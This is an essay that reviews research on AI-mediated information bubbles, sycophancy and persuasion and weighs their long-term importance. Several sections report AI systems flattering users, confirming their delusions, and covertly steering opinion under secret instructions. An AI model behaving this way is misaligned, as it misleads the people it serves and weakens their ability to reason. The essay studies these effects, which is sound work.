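# Does AI-mediated withdrawal into personalised information bubbles matter for the long-run future?

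## What is an AI-mediated information bubble, and why would anyone link it to the far future?

An AI-mediated bubble is an information environment in which AI systems filter, write or discuss most of what a person takes in, so the person rarely encounters outside views. Recommendation feeds have filtered information for years, and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also write and discuss it. Some researchers worry that many people will move into such environments, and that the effects could outlast those people by a very long time. Several of these researchers also think the worry could easily be overblown.

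*Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026), a thought experiment about fully private media, describes a day in the life of a woman called Maya. She wakes to a news podcast that a system put together overnight from topics she likes. She reads about a novelist she adores, whom nobody else has heard of because the system invented him for her. On the train she watches a series she started generating the night before. At work her assistant rewrites every incoming message in the tone she prefers. A colleague mentions a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster. Maya has seen one too, but doesn't ask whether it was the same one. In the evening she turns down a dinner invitation because she has nothing to talk about that anyone else would have seen, and chats for an hour with Lira, her AI companion.

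Maya has no tutor, but the example could easily include one, or a single assistant that handles all her news, lessons, entertainment and advice. Sarkar describes a partly similar case, in which a child grows up from birth on media made only for her, while a model translates everything other people say into her private idiom. Both cases are fictional, but products already exist for parts of them. Sarkar points to Showrunner, a platform that generates whole seasons of television from its users' ideas. Withdrawal here means moving into an AI-mediated bubble, and other people may not notice it. Maya still commutes, answers her messages and sits in meetings.

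### Filter bubbles, epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

The older term is "filter bubble", which the activist Eli Pariser introduced in his 2011 book of that name. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, describes websites that use past clicks to predict what each visitor will want next, creating a "unique universe of information for each of us". Pariser thought three things about this were new. A person is alone in a filter bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, because Google does not tell users what it has inferred about them. And people do not choose to enter it, whereas viewers choose to turn on Fox News. Maya is alone in her bubble, but the other two points fit her less well, because someone who tells an assistant which topics and tone to prefer has chosen a filter and knows it is there, even if she never learns what it removed.

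In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that people often confuse two different things when they talk about bubbles and echo chambers. Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief) as a setting that leaves out other views, often by accident. Nguyen's example is a social network of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, which would carry excellent news about opera and avant-garde art but might miss the country's slide into fascism, even though every source in it is sound. Filter bubbles are the epistemic bubbles that technology produces, but people can also create epistemic bubbles by moving to a neighbourhood full of people like themselves.

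Bubbles also make people overconfident. If someone chooses diet advisers who already believe in the Paleo diet, the advisers' agreement is very weak evidence for the diet, because the selection guaranteed that they would agree.

In an echo chamber, people do hear other views but distrust the sources in advance. Nguyen takes the idea from a study of American conservative talk radio by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella. By their account, the host Rush Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and explained in advance why anybody would disagree with him, so a listener who later met a critic already had a reason to dismiss the criticism. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group with a large gap in trust between members and outsiders, where membership requires some core beliefs that support the gap.

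John Basl and Omri Leshem illustrate the difference between a bubble and an echo chamber in *Breaking ChatGPT to fix Echo Chambers?*, a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. A young Bostonian who has never left New England believes that Dunkin' Donuts is the world's most popular coffee chain. If he is in a bubble, he looks up the figures, finds that Starbucks has nearly three times as many branches, and changes his mind. If he is in an echo chamber, he takes the same figures to be the work of people out to defeat Dunkin'. Supplying the missing facts can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. The argument that AI-mediated bubbles could last for centuries therefore depends on their being, or becoming, more like echo chambers.

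Basl and Leshem suspect that enough time with one-sided information might weaken a person's habits of weighing evidence, until new facts no longer help. They base this on an analogy with language models, which degrade when developers train them on the output of earlier models. The analogy is a reason to investigate the possibility, but only weak evidence for it.

Different fields use "echo chamber" and "bubble" differently, which makes the research harder to interpret. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, cites a distinction in which users create echo chambers by reinforcing their own interests, while the system creates filter bubbles by narrowing what it offers. Neither definition involves trust, so a study that reports an "echo chamber" may well have measured a bubble in Nguyen's sense.

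### What AI adds to an ordinary feed

A feed selects. An AI assistant selects too, and it can also produce material to order and talk about it.

Selection can narrow even without personalisation. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment on a live-events platform that kept no user profiles. People who searched by chatting with an AI covered an average of 1.10 distinct segments of the catalogue, compared with 1.87 for people who used ordinary filters and 1.62 for people who used a hybrid of the two. The paper calls this an echo chamber, although the participants did not learn to distrust anything. The narrowing probably occurs because people ask a chatbot for what they already have in mind, and it answers the question. It is unclear how far a result about event listings applies to politics or religion.

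AI can produce material for a single person, which removes a limit on how isolated an information bubble can become. A newspaper article needs a writer and enough readers to pay for the writer, so even a very partisan reader shared it with others. In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argue that there is little reason to send two people the same article when a model can just as easily write two. They imagine a fan of Ohio State's college football team who gets a steady supply of generated articles, podcasts and conspiracy theories about a rival team, and whose picture of the sport becomes incompatible with everyone else's, including other Ohio State fans'. This is a prediction in an opinion piece, but the economics behind it are straightforward.

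*When the Loop Closes* (2026) argues that a chatbot can confirm a person's outlook without selecting anything, by reflecting the outlook back and elaborating it in conversation. A language model produces text that coheres with its context window, the text it takes as input. If that window holds a user's account of himself and his beliefs, coherent output will tend to extend the account rather than correct it. A related and better-known fault is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

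Someone with a slanted feed still reads the articles and draws conclusions from them, but an AI assistant can do that part as well. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that personalised models could speed up filter-bubble effects for this reason, since they mediate the analysis and synthesis of information as well as its discovery. The paper still favours personalisation, within limits and with explicit requirements for diversity, and it identifies an opposite epistemic risk in training one model on everybody's pooled preferences. Sarkar likewise thinks that an AI tutor which raises conflicting evidence and targets each user's blind spots could in principle make people harder to fool than broadcast media ever did, so the technology alone does not determine whether an assistant will worsen filter bubbles or counter them.

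### Who chooses the bubble, and who shares it

People can enter a bubble by choice, by drift or by someone else's decision. A person who thinks the internet is full of manipulation may deliberately let an AI she trusts screen what she sees. Maya drifts into her bubble through a series of pleasant steps, without ever deciding to stop hearing from other people. Parents can decide for their children, and governments for their citizens. Nguyen notes that some people grow up in echo chambers and never had a say.

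The three often mix. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, describes Claire, who grew up among racists, came to believe that white people are superior, and later learns that science does not support the belief. She is free to drop it, but Coeckelbergh argues that AI can make this harder without taking the freedom away. A propagandist may target her on purpose, or she may look for other views and find that algorithms tuned to her past keep showing her the old ones, without anyone intending it. In the second case, her upbringing put her in the bubble and drift keeps her there. The remedy depends on how a person got into the bubble and what keeps them there. Changing a default setting might help Maya, but it would do nothing for a child whose parents picked the setting.

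Bubbles also differ in how many people share one. Maya is alone in hers, a condition Sarkar calls "the crowd of one", whereas Nguyen's echo chambers are communities. Private bubbles reduce common ground, and Bergstrom and Ogbunu expect a society made up of them to be incapable of making good collective decisions. But the errors of millions of unrelated bubbles may differ enough to partly cancel out, in an election for instance. Members of a group bubble can still act together, but they share the same errors. Bubbles are correlated when their members err in the same direction, so that the errors add up. Private bubbles can be correlated too, if one company's model runs them all. Maya and the man laughing at his own screen across the aisle are watching different programmes, but both programmes could have the same slant.

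### Terms for the long run

The harm at issue is epistemic, meaning damage to the ability of people or societies to form accurate beliefs and reason well. It is fairly easy to see why that would be bad for the people concerned, but much less obvious why it should matter in a million years. Writers who think it might matter that far ahead have their own terms for explaining why.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 10, the same as losing 10 for certain. A small chance of an enormous loss can therefore outweigh a certain but modest one. This reasoning leads longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, to take some improbable outcomes seriously, but it also makes their arguments easy to exaggerate.

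In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve showing how well things are going at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. If a change moves the curve from v(t) to w(t), the value of that change is the area between the two, ∫(w(t) − v(t)) dt. Extinction ends the curve, while a trajectory change, which is a lasting change in how good the future is given that civilisation survives, raises or lowers it. On this model, a permanent 1 per cent drop in the curve's height loses as much expected value as a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction. A much deeper drop loses almost nothing by comparison if it ends after fifty years and has no lasting effects.

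Much therefore depends on whether the effects last. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if an observer would have been notably uncertain beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, but afterwards would give far fewer outcomes more than a trivial probability. Extinction qualifies, as would an event after which everyone with power holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely ever to adopt others.

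William MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, while some of the central cases involve rulers who could change course at any time but never do. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he prefers the term in the title, which he uses for an effect that could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the future's expected value. He is answering the objection that, extinction aside, the effects of present actions "wash out" over long enough periods. For information bubbles, predictability may be the hardest condition to meet, because almost any large social change will alter the far future somehow, and the argument needs a reason to expect a change for the worse.

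Even a temporary effect can matter for the long-run future if it makes something irreversible more likely while it lasts. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* entry, following Ord's book *The Precipice*, defines a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is roughly extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A decade of badly confused public debate would be a risk factor if governments had to deal with an engineered pandemic or very powerful AI during that decade.

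Both routes run through deliberation, the process by which people and societies work out what is true and what they want. Many hopes for the long run depend on it. In this setting, philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" to mean the views a person would hold after thinking long and well with good information. One hope is that people whose values now differ would reach reasonable views this way. People whose assistants shield them from unwelcome arguments might never start that kind of thinking.

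### Where the worry came from

The worry began with persuasion, and bubbles were one of its expected consequences. Kokotajlo (2020) wrote *Persuasion Tools* when GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, was new. His list of tools included "feeders", the algorithms that decide what people read, and chatbots with millions of daily users that a company could tune for engagement and later retrain to promote an ideology. He expected ideological movements to use such tools on their own followers as well as on outsiders, which would make the ideologies harder to dislodge. He predicted "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", and did not expect a sudden change. He thought even a modest decline mattered because a society that reasons worse is worse at noticing and solving problems, including the problem of keeping AI safe. He gave a 5 per cent chance that the subject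 would prove more important than AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

A year later, Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, explained how AI persuasion could lead people to withdraw, drawing heavily on Shulman's ideas. She argued that people generally want to keep their ideologies and pass them on, but that transmission is unreliable, and children in particular often end up believing something else. Persuasive AI could make it reliable. Everybody else would then have a reason to let themselves and their children see only material that matched their own ideology, for fear that a rival's AI might change their minds. At the extreme, she thought this could lead to "completely isolated ideological clades", groups as separate as the branches of an evolutionary tree, or to stable authoritarianism.

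Barnes also described an assistant that could bring this about. It is right about everyday matters that its users can check, so they come to trust it on matters they cannot check and let it summarise the news for them. She gave a 30 per cent chance that such an assistant would be feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but called her figures "very made-up numbers".

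She also had doubts about her scenario. She thought that social media probably had not increased polarisation, and that most earlier alarms about epistemic decline had been wrong, so new ones should meet a higher standard of evidence. She expected evolution to have left people fairly resistant to manipulation by strangers. She still took the scenario seriously because friends and spouses probably influence opinions far more than advertisements do, and until recently nobody could give that sort of sustained attention to large numbers of people. Overall, she judged the threat perhaps a tenth as large as that from misaligned AI.

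Writers mapping AI's possible long-term effects soon included epistemic processes among five main areas, alongside scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, and the values that steer the future. Later versions of the worry about epistemic processes focus on people using AI to shelter themselves from outside ideas. In one scenario, a religious enclave uses AI to keep its faith unchanged for centuries.

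### The argument in five links

Put together, the case that AI-mediated bubbles matter for the far future needs five things to be true.

1. People withdraw. Enough of them must come to live mostly inside such bubbles. This fails if they get bored, if work and friends keep bringing the outside in, or if most assistants turn out to broaden what their users see.
2. Beliefs become fixed. Life in the bubble must leave people unable or unwilling to revise their views when better evidence does arrive. If the bubbles are only gaps in coverage, a few facts may burst them.
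3. The effect lasts, or comes at a decisive time. Either the bubbles survive for generations, or they coincide with choices that nobody can later undo. A passing fashion in a quiet century would do neither.
4. Those affected have influence. They must keep some hold on institutions, or on the values that later generations inherit. Otherwise the harm, however sad, stays mostly with them.
5. The loss is large beside other risks. Extinction, a takeover by AI systems and the concentration of power in a few hands compete for the same attention, and a real effect could still be small next to them.

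We can give each of the first four links a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is about 6 per cent if each has a probability of 50 per cent, and about 41 per cent if each has a probability of 80 per cent. People who disagree moderately about each link can therefore disagree widely about the whole chain. The links are also matters of degree and can trade off against one another. If the decisive choices fall within a few years, beliefs need to stay fixed only for those years, and a small group in key positions could do more damage than a withdrawn majority.

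## Are people already withdrawing, and does personalised AI change what they believe?

Researchers can already study the first two links, withdrawal and fixed beliefs, because hundreds of millions of people use feeds and chatbots. Their studies measure exposure (what a person sees) and belief (what the person comes to think), which are easy to confuse. A feed can greatly narrow exposure without changing what people believe, for instance if its users skim past most of it or already held the opinions it repeats.

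### What narrower feeds changed

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to analyse 2020 data on every active adult user in the United States. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 per cent from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political content and news each made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

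For three months around that year's presidential election, the same researchers ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting users. They ranked all like-minded content lower in some users' feeds, which cut its share to 36.2 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. These users saw less uncivil language and a little more content from the other side, although most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures of attitude, including ideological extremity, hostility between the parties and belief in false claims, and found no measurable difference on any of them. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a difference of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

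This is good evidence that reducing like-minded content for three months does not change people's views, but weaker evidence about what increasing it does. If years of like-minded content had already shaped people's views by 2020, three months of seeing somewhat less would probably not have reversed the effect. Nyhan and colleagues reduced such content rather than increasing it for ethical reasons.

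In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made video recommendations more slanted. They built an imitation of YouTube, stocked it with recommendations from the real site, and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants. In three of them, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose the next one from four suggestions. For some participants, the suggestions were split evenly between the two sides. For others, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched.

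The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Compared with the balanced system, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. Most of the estimated effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. People who watched such a sequence ended up with much the same opinions as people who watched videos that were all equally extreme.

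Each participant watched for 15 to 30 minutes in a single session, so the experiments cannot show the effects of years of viewing, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also cannot rule out effects on a small group of unusually susceptible viewers. Liu and colleagues report mixed results from other experiments on feeds. Some found that feeds polarise people, others found no effect, and one suggested that shielding people from opposing views may help, because those views can provoke a backlash.

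### How many people get news and advice from chatbots

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report* (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The share who use a chatbot for news each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent, according to a University of Oxford summary, and just 1 per cent call chatbots their main source, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 17 per cent get news this way, against 5 per cent of the oldest group. The figure is also high, at 18 per cent, among self-described news lovers, who presumably have plenty of other sources.

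The survey also found that social media and video networks have overtaken both television and news organisations' own websites as the most widely used source of news. Algorithms therefore already choose much of what people see. If Facebook in 2020 is any guide, though, people's feeds still include a fair amount from outside their bubbles. Only about one person in a hundred relies mainly on an AI that writes and explains the news as well as selecting it. Less reassuringly, only 37 per cent of those surveyed trust the news, the lowest share since the institute began measuring in 2015. But low trust in the news does not by itself create an echo chamber, because people who distrust the news need not trust any one group instead.

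People seldom talk to chatbots about politics. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 250,000 US conversations from the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections (cited in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation.

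Personal advice may be a more important route into a bubble, because it can displace conversations with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which followed a representative US sample for three weeks. By the end, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives. When participants could choose among styles of response, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because it gave better advice. Of all the trials so far, this one comes closest to showing withdrawal in progress. It shows a change in whom people want to talk to, but it doesn't show them turning down company,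 as Maya does when she declines dinner because she has nothing to say.

Some of this may happen even when the AI has little information about a person. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and in how competent and useful they found it, came mostly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Personalisation did make some difference to how participants sought advice and what they disclosed. The trial lasted only five days and did not measure political or religious belief.

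### What agreement does to people

An early experiment found that people searched more one-sidedly with a chatbot than with a search engine. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used a search engine and others a chatbot, and both drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. The researchers scored how far each person's queries leaned towards their existing view. Search-engine users averaged about 1.5 per cent and chatbot users 15 to 16 per cent. Participants' stated attitudes did not change significantly, and chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than those of search-engine users. However, when participants then read one article supporting their view and one opposing it, chatbot users showed a larger gap in how much they agreed with each.

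In a second experiment, the researchers secretly biased some of the chatbots towards the user's opinion. People who used these averaged 43 per cent on the same measure, against about 16 per cent with a neutral chatbot. Participants did not rate these chatbots as significantly more biased than neutral ones. They did notice when a chatbot was biased against their opinion, but this bias did not make their queries significantly more open-minded. The chatbots ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the exact percentages are out of date, but later research has also found that people have difficulty noticing a bias they share.

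*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their views to chatbots that challenged them, and chose them when they could. Short conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging chatbots made them less so. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. The experiments also separated the effects of validation and one-sided selection of facts, which usually occur together in sycophantic answers. The one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while the validation made the conversations enjoyable. An assistant could therefore, in principle, be warm without distorting its user's view of the world.

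These chatbots were designed to be sycophantic, but ordinary ones also tend to side with the user, though less strongly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three further experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

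*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers, a non-political task. Among the 105 people who had help from a GPT chatbot with its default behaviour, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. This effect (0.24 standard deviations) is small by the usual conventions, and individuals varied widely. Other participants saw random sequences that fitted the true rule, so they had to deal with examples they had not expected.

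The experiments show that people become somewhat surer of themselves after an AI agrees with them for a few minutes, but most measured this straight afterwards, so they don't show that beliefs become fixed. People's preference for an assistant that agrees with them may be more worrying for the long run. If they choose that assistant and regard it as neutral, they could drift into a bubble without noticing and would have no obvious reason to leave.

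### Whether knowing the user makes it worse

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) warned in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that personalised models might combine the known faults of language models with those of recommendation systems, reinforcing individuals' biases and dividing society into echo chambers. They had no data of their own, and they also listed benefits, such as accommodating values that a single standard model would leave out. Two later studies tested part of this prediction, that a model given information about its user will agree with them more.

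*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 US college students, who made about 90 queries each. The researchers asked five models for personal advice, with and without this history. A short memory profile of the user, of the kind many chatbots now keep, raised the rate of overly agreeable advice by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable even when given a made-up conversation unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from long conversations in general.

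The students also rated political explanations from two of the models. The explanations moved towards a student's own politics, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer those politics. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71 per cent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent.

A drawback of such tests is that agreeing with someone is often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model validates a claim it should correct or qualify. They wrote 3,298 test messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference,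 so the models were responding to the match between the person and the claim. The effect fell to about 4 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message.

All 14 models got worse with a matching profile, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). They differed even more without any profile, when rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent. The choice of model therefore matters much more than whether it has a profile of the user. Developers can evidently build a model that has a profile of its user and still corrects them. Whether they keep doing so depends partly on what customers want.

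Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the models agreed inappropriately 34 per cent of the time on average when a message signalled that its writer was not open to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent when the writer sounded receptive. Assistants may therefore be least likely to correct the people who most need it. But the users were invented, and the researchers call the personalisation experiment a stress test, not an estimate of how often real assistants behave this way.

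### What turns up in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using other AI models to classify them so that no person had to read private chats. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values.

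About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In such cases the AI might confirm a user's belief that family members and intelligence services were conspiring against them, or that the user was a prophet. The AI most often validated what the user already thought, and seldom invented the delusion itself. Users typically sought this validation and built on each reply. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. They regard this as a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice rarely return to say so.

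The rates depend heavily on the subject. Counting both moderate and severe cases, about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, as did about 5 per cent on society and culture. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all use. Someone who uses an assistant mainly as a confidant may therefore have a much higher rate than the overall average. Even at the low average rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases of potential belief distortion.

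In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, since the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the finding that people prefer validating chatbots, and suggests that training models on user approval would produce more of this behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human ratings that developers use for training. Raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when agreement was appropriate. So the commercial pressure towards flattery is probably real but not overwhelming.

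The main limit of the Claude data for studying bubbles is that it covers each conversation in isolation, so it cannot show whether the user later consulted other sources, such as a sister, a doctor or a newspaper.

### AI can also talk people out of their beliefs

Some of the best evidence that beliefs can change comes from experiments with AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with a language model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that this worked even when participants thought the AI was a human. Velez and colleagues cite a review in which the average reduction across nine trials was 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median level of belief to about the 33rd percentile. Conspiracy theories often include a reason to distrust the experts who deny them, so believers resemble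 members of an echo chamber. Even so, patiently presenting relevant facts weakened the beliefs of many participants. However, they had agreed to take part in a study, and someone with an agreeable AI assistant may never start such a conversation.

AI is now more persuasive in text than the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who began on the opposite side, 48 per cent ended up supporting the persuader's position after talking to the AI, compared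 with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. People can evidently change their minds when given enough relevant information. An AI that supplied as much information for only one side every day would have the same advantage.

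Velez and colleagues tested whether such power carries over to everyday use. They built a chatbot platform with the usual features and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, then one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

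Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in a yes-or-no vote. One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to mention basic income. It did so in 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never heard about it. But the effect was small even among people who heard the intended argument. Being in the covert group raised their share by 51 percentage points, so the effect on them was roughly 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also weak because they were passing remarks, with a median of 54 words per conversation.

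The covert chatbot also had a drawback for its operator, because users rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A cruder attempt would presumably be easier to spot. People noticed in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

These two studies make it seem less likely that a company could create a shared bubble by quietly steering its users towards an opinion they do not hold. They bear less directly on a bubble that confirms what its occupant already thinks, because Velez and colleagues' chatbot always argued against the user, and people notice opposition more readily than support. However, an assistant that controls the news as well as the conversation, as it would in an AI-mediated bubble, can create its own openings to make an argument.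 After five weeks of the study, only a third of the covert group had heard the argument, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Within three weeks, the share had almost doubled.

In *AI Epistemic Risks*, a broad review of the field, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) conclude that feedback between people and AI systems is already making ideas more alike and may lead to fragmentation. Their review suggests that splintering into private worlds may not be the first problem to arrive. If so, bubbles in the near future would tend to be correlated.

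### From a few weeks to a whole life

Few people so far live in anything like Maya's bubble. Agreeable chatbots make their users somewhat more certain, and people can still be persuaded when somebody tries. But the argument about the far future concerns a situation in which AI handles nearly all the information a person takes in, for years or from birth. The existing trials cannot settle what would happen then, for several reasons.

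One limitation is that participants kept their other sources of information. Nyhan and colleagues removed about a third of the like-minded content from one website. The voters who used Velez and colleagues' chatbot had at least ten conversations a week with it, but were otherwise free to read, watch and talk to anyone or anything they liked. Those other sources may have kept the effects small, and an experiment that leaves them in place cannot show what happens when they disappear. The people around each participant also went on as before. If a whole family or congregation withdrew together, nobody in it would be left to mention what the others had missed.

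The long-run effect also depends on whether these small shifts accumulate. If an effect of 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks simply added up, it would reach 2.2 standard deviations after ten years, or about 65 such periods, which is enormous. If each new nudge only replaced the last one as it faded, the effect would still be 0.034. Velez and colleagues saw no sign of growth in their weekly surveys, and in a side experiment with a more direct conversation about social media, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations within three weeks. Both results suggest that the effects fade, but the weekly estimates were too imprecise to rule out slow growth. Ibrahim and colleagues did find a change that emerged over weeks, though it was in whom people turn to for advice, not in what they believe.

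Researchers are unlikely to run a more direct test, such as keeping volunteers in an information bubble for a decade, when they hesitated even to add like-minded posts to a Facebook feed for three months. Better evidence will probably have to come from following people who choose to use AI heavily, and then it will be difficult to tell whether the AI changed them or they were already different.

The largest gap in these trials is that they didn't include children. The participants were registered voters, adult Facebook users, college students and online survey workers, who had all formed their views before they used a chatbot and could compare its answers with what they already knew. A child who gets lessons, stories and news from the same AI system has much less to compare its answers with. We can therefore infer little about how such a child would turn out from adults who grow slightly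 more confident after a conversation with a flattering AI.

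## How could repeated conversation with an AI fix a belief in place?

A person who leans towards a belief and keeps asking an agreeable AI about it can become nearly certain of it without learning anything. When she mentions her leaning, the AI replies with evidence that fits it. She takes the reply as independent support, although the AI chose the evidence because of what she had said. Her next question then reflects a stronger belief, and the AI again replies with evidence that fits.

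Suppose a user is 60 per cent confident that a food additive is harmful, so her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, she should multiply these odds by how many times likelier the AI's answer would be if she were right than if she were wrong. If she treats each agreeing answer as twice as likely if she is right, each one doubles her odds. Five such answers raise them to 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48 to 1, or about 98 per cent confidence.

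But if the AI would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, its agreement is not evidence. Each answer multiplies the odds by 1, so a user who knows this should still be at 60 per cent after any number of answers. Most real assistants probably fall in between. If one agrees with true claims 90 per cent of the time and with false claims 80 per cent of the time, each agreeing answer multiplies the odds by 1.125, and five of them justify a confidence of 73 per cent. That figure assumes the answers rest on different evidence, and five answers that all come from the same article should count as one.

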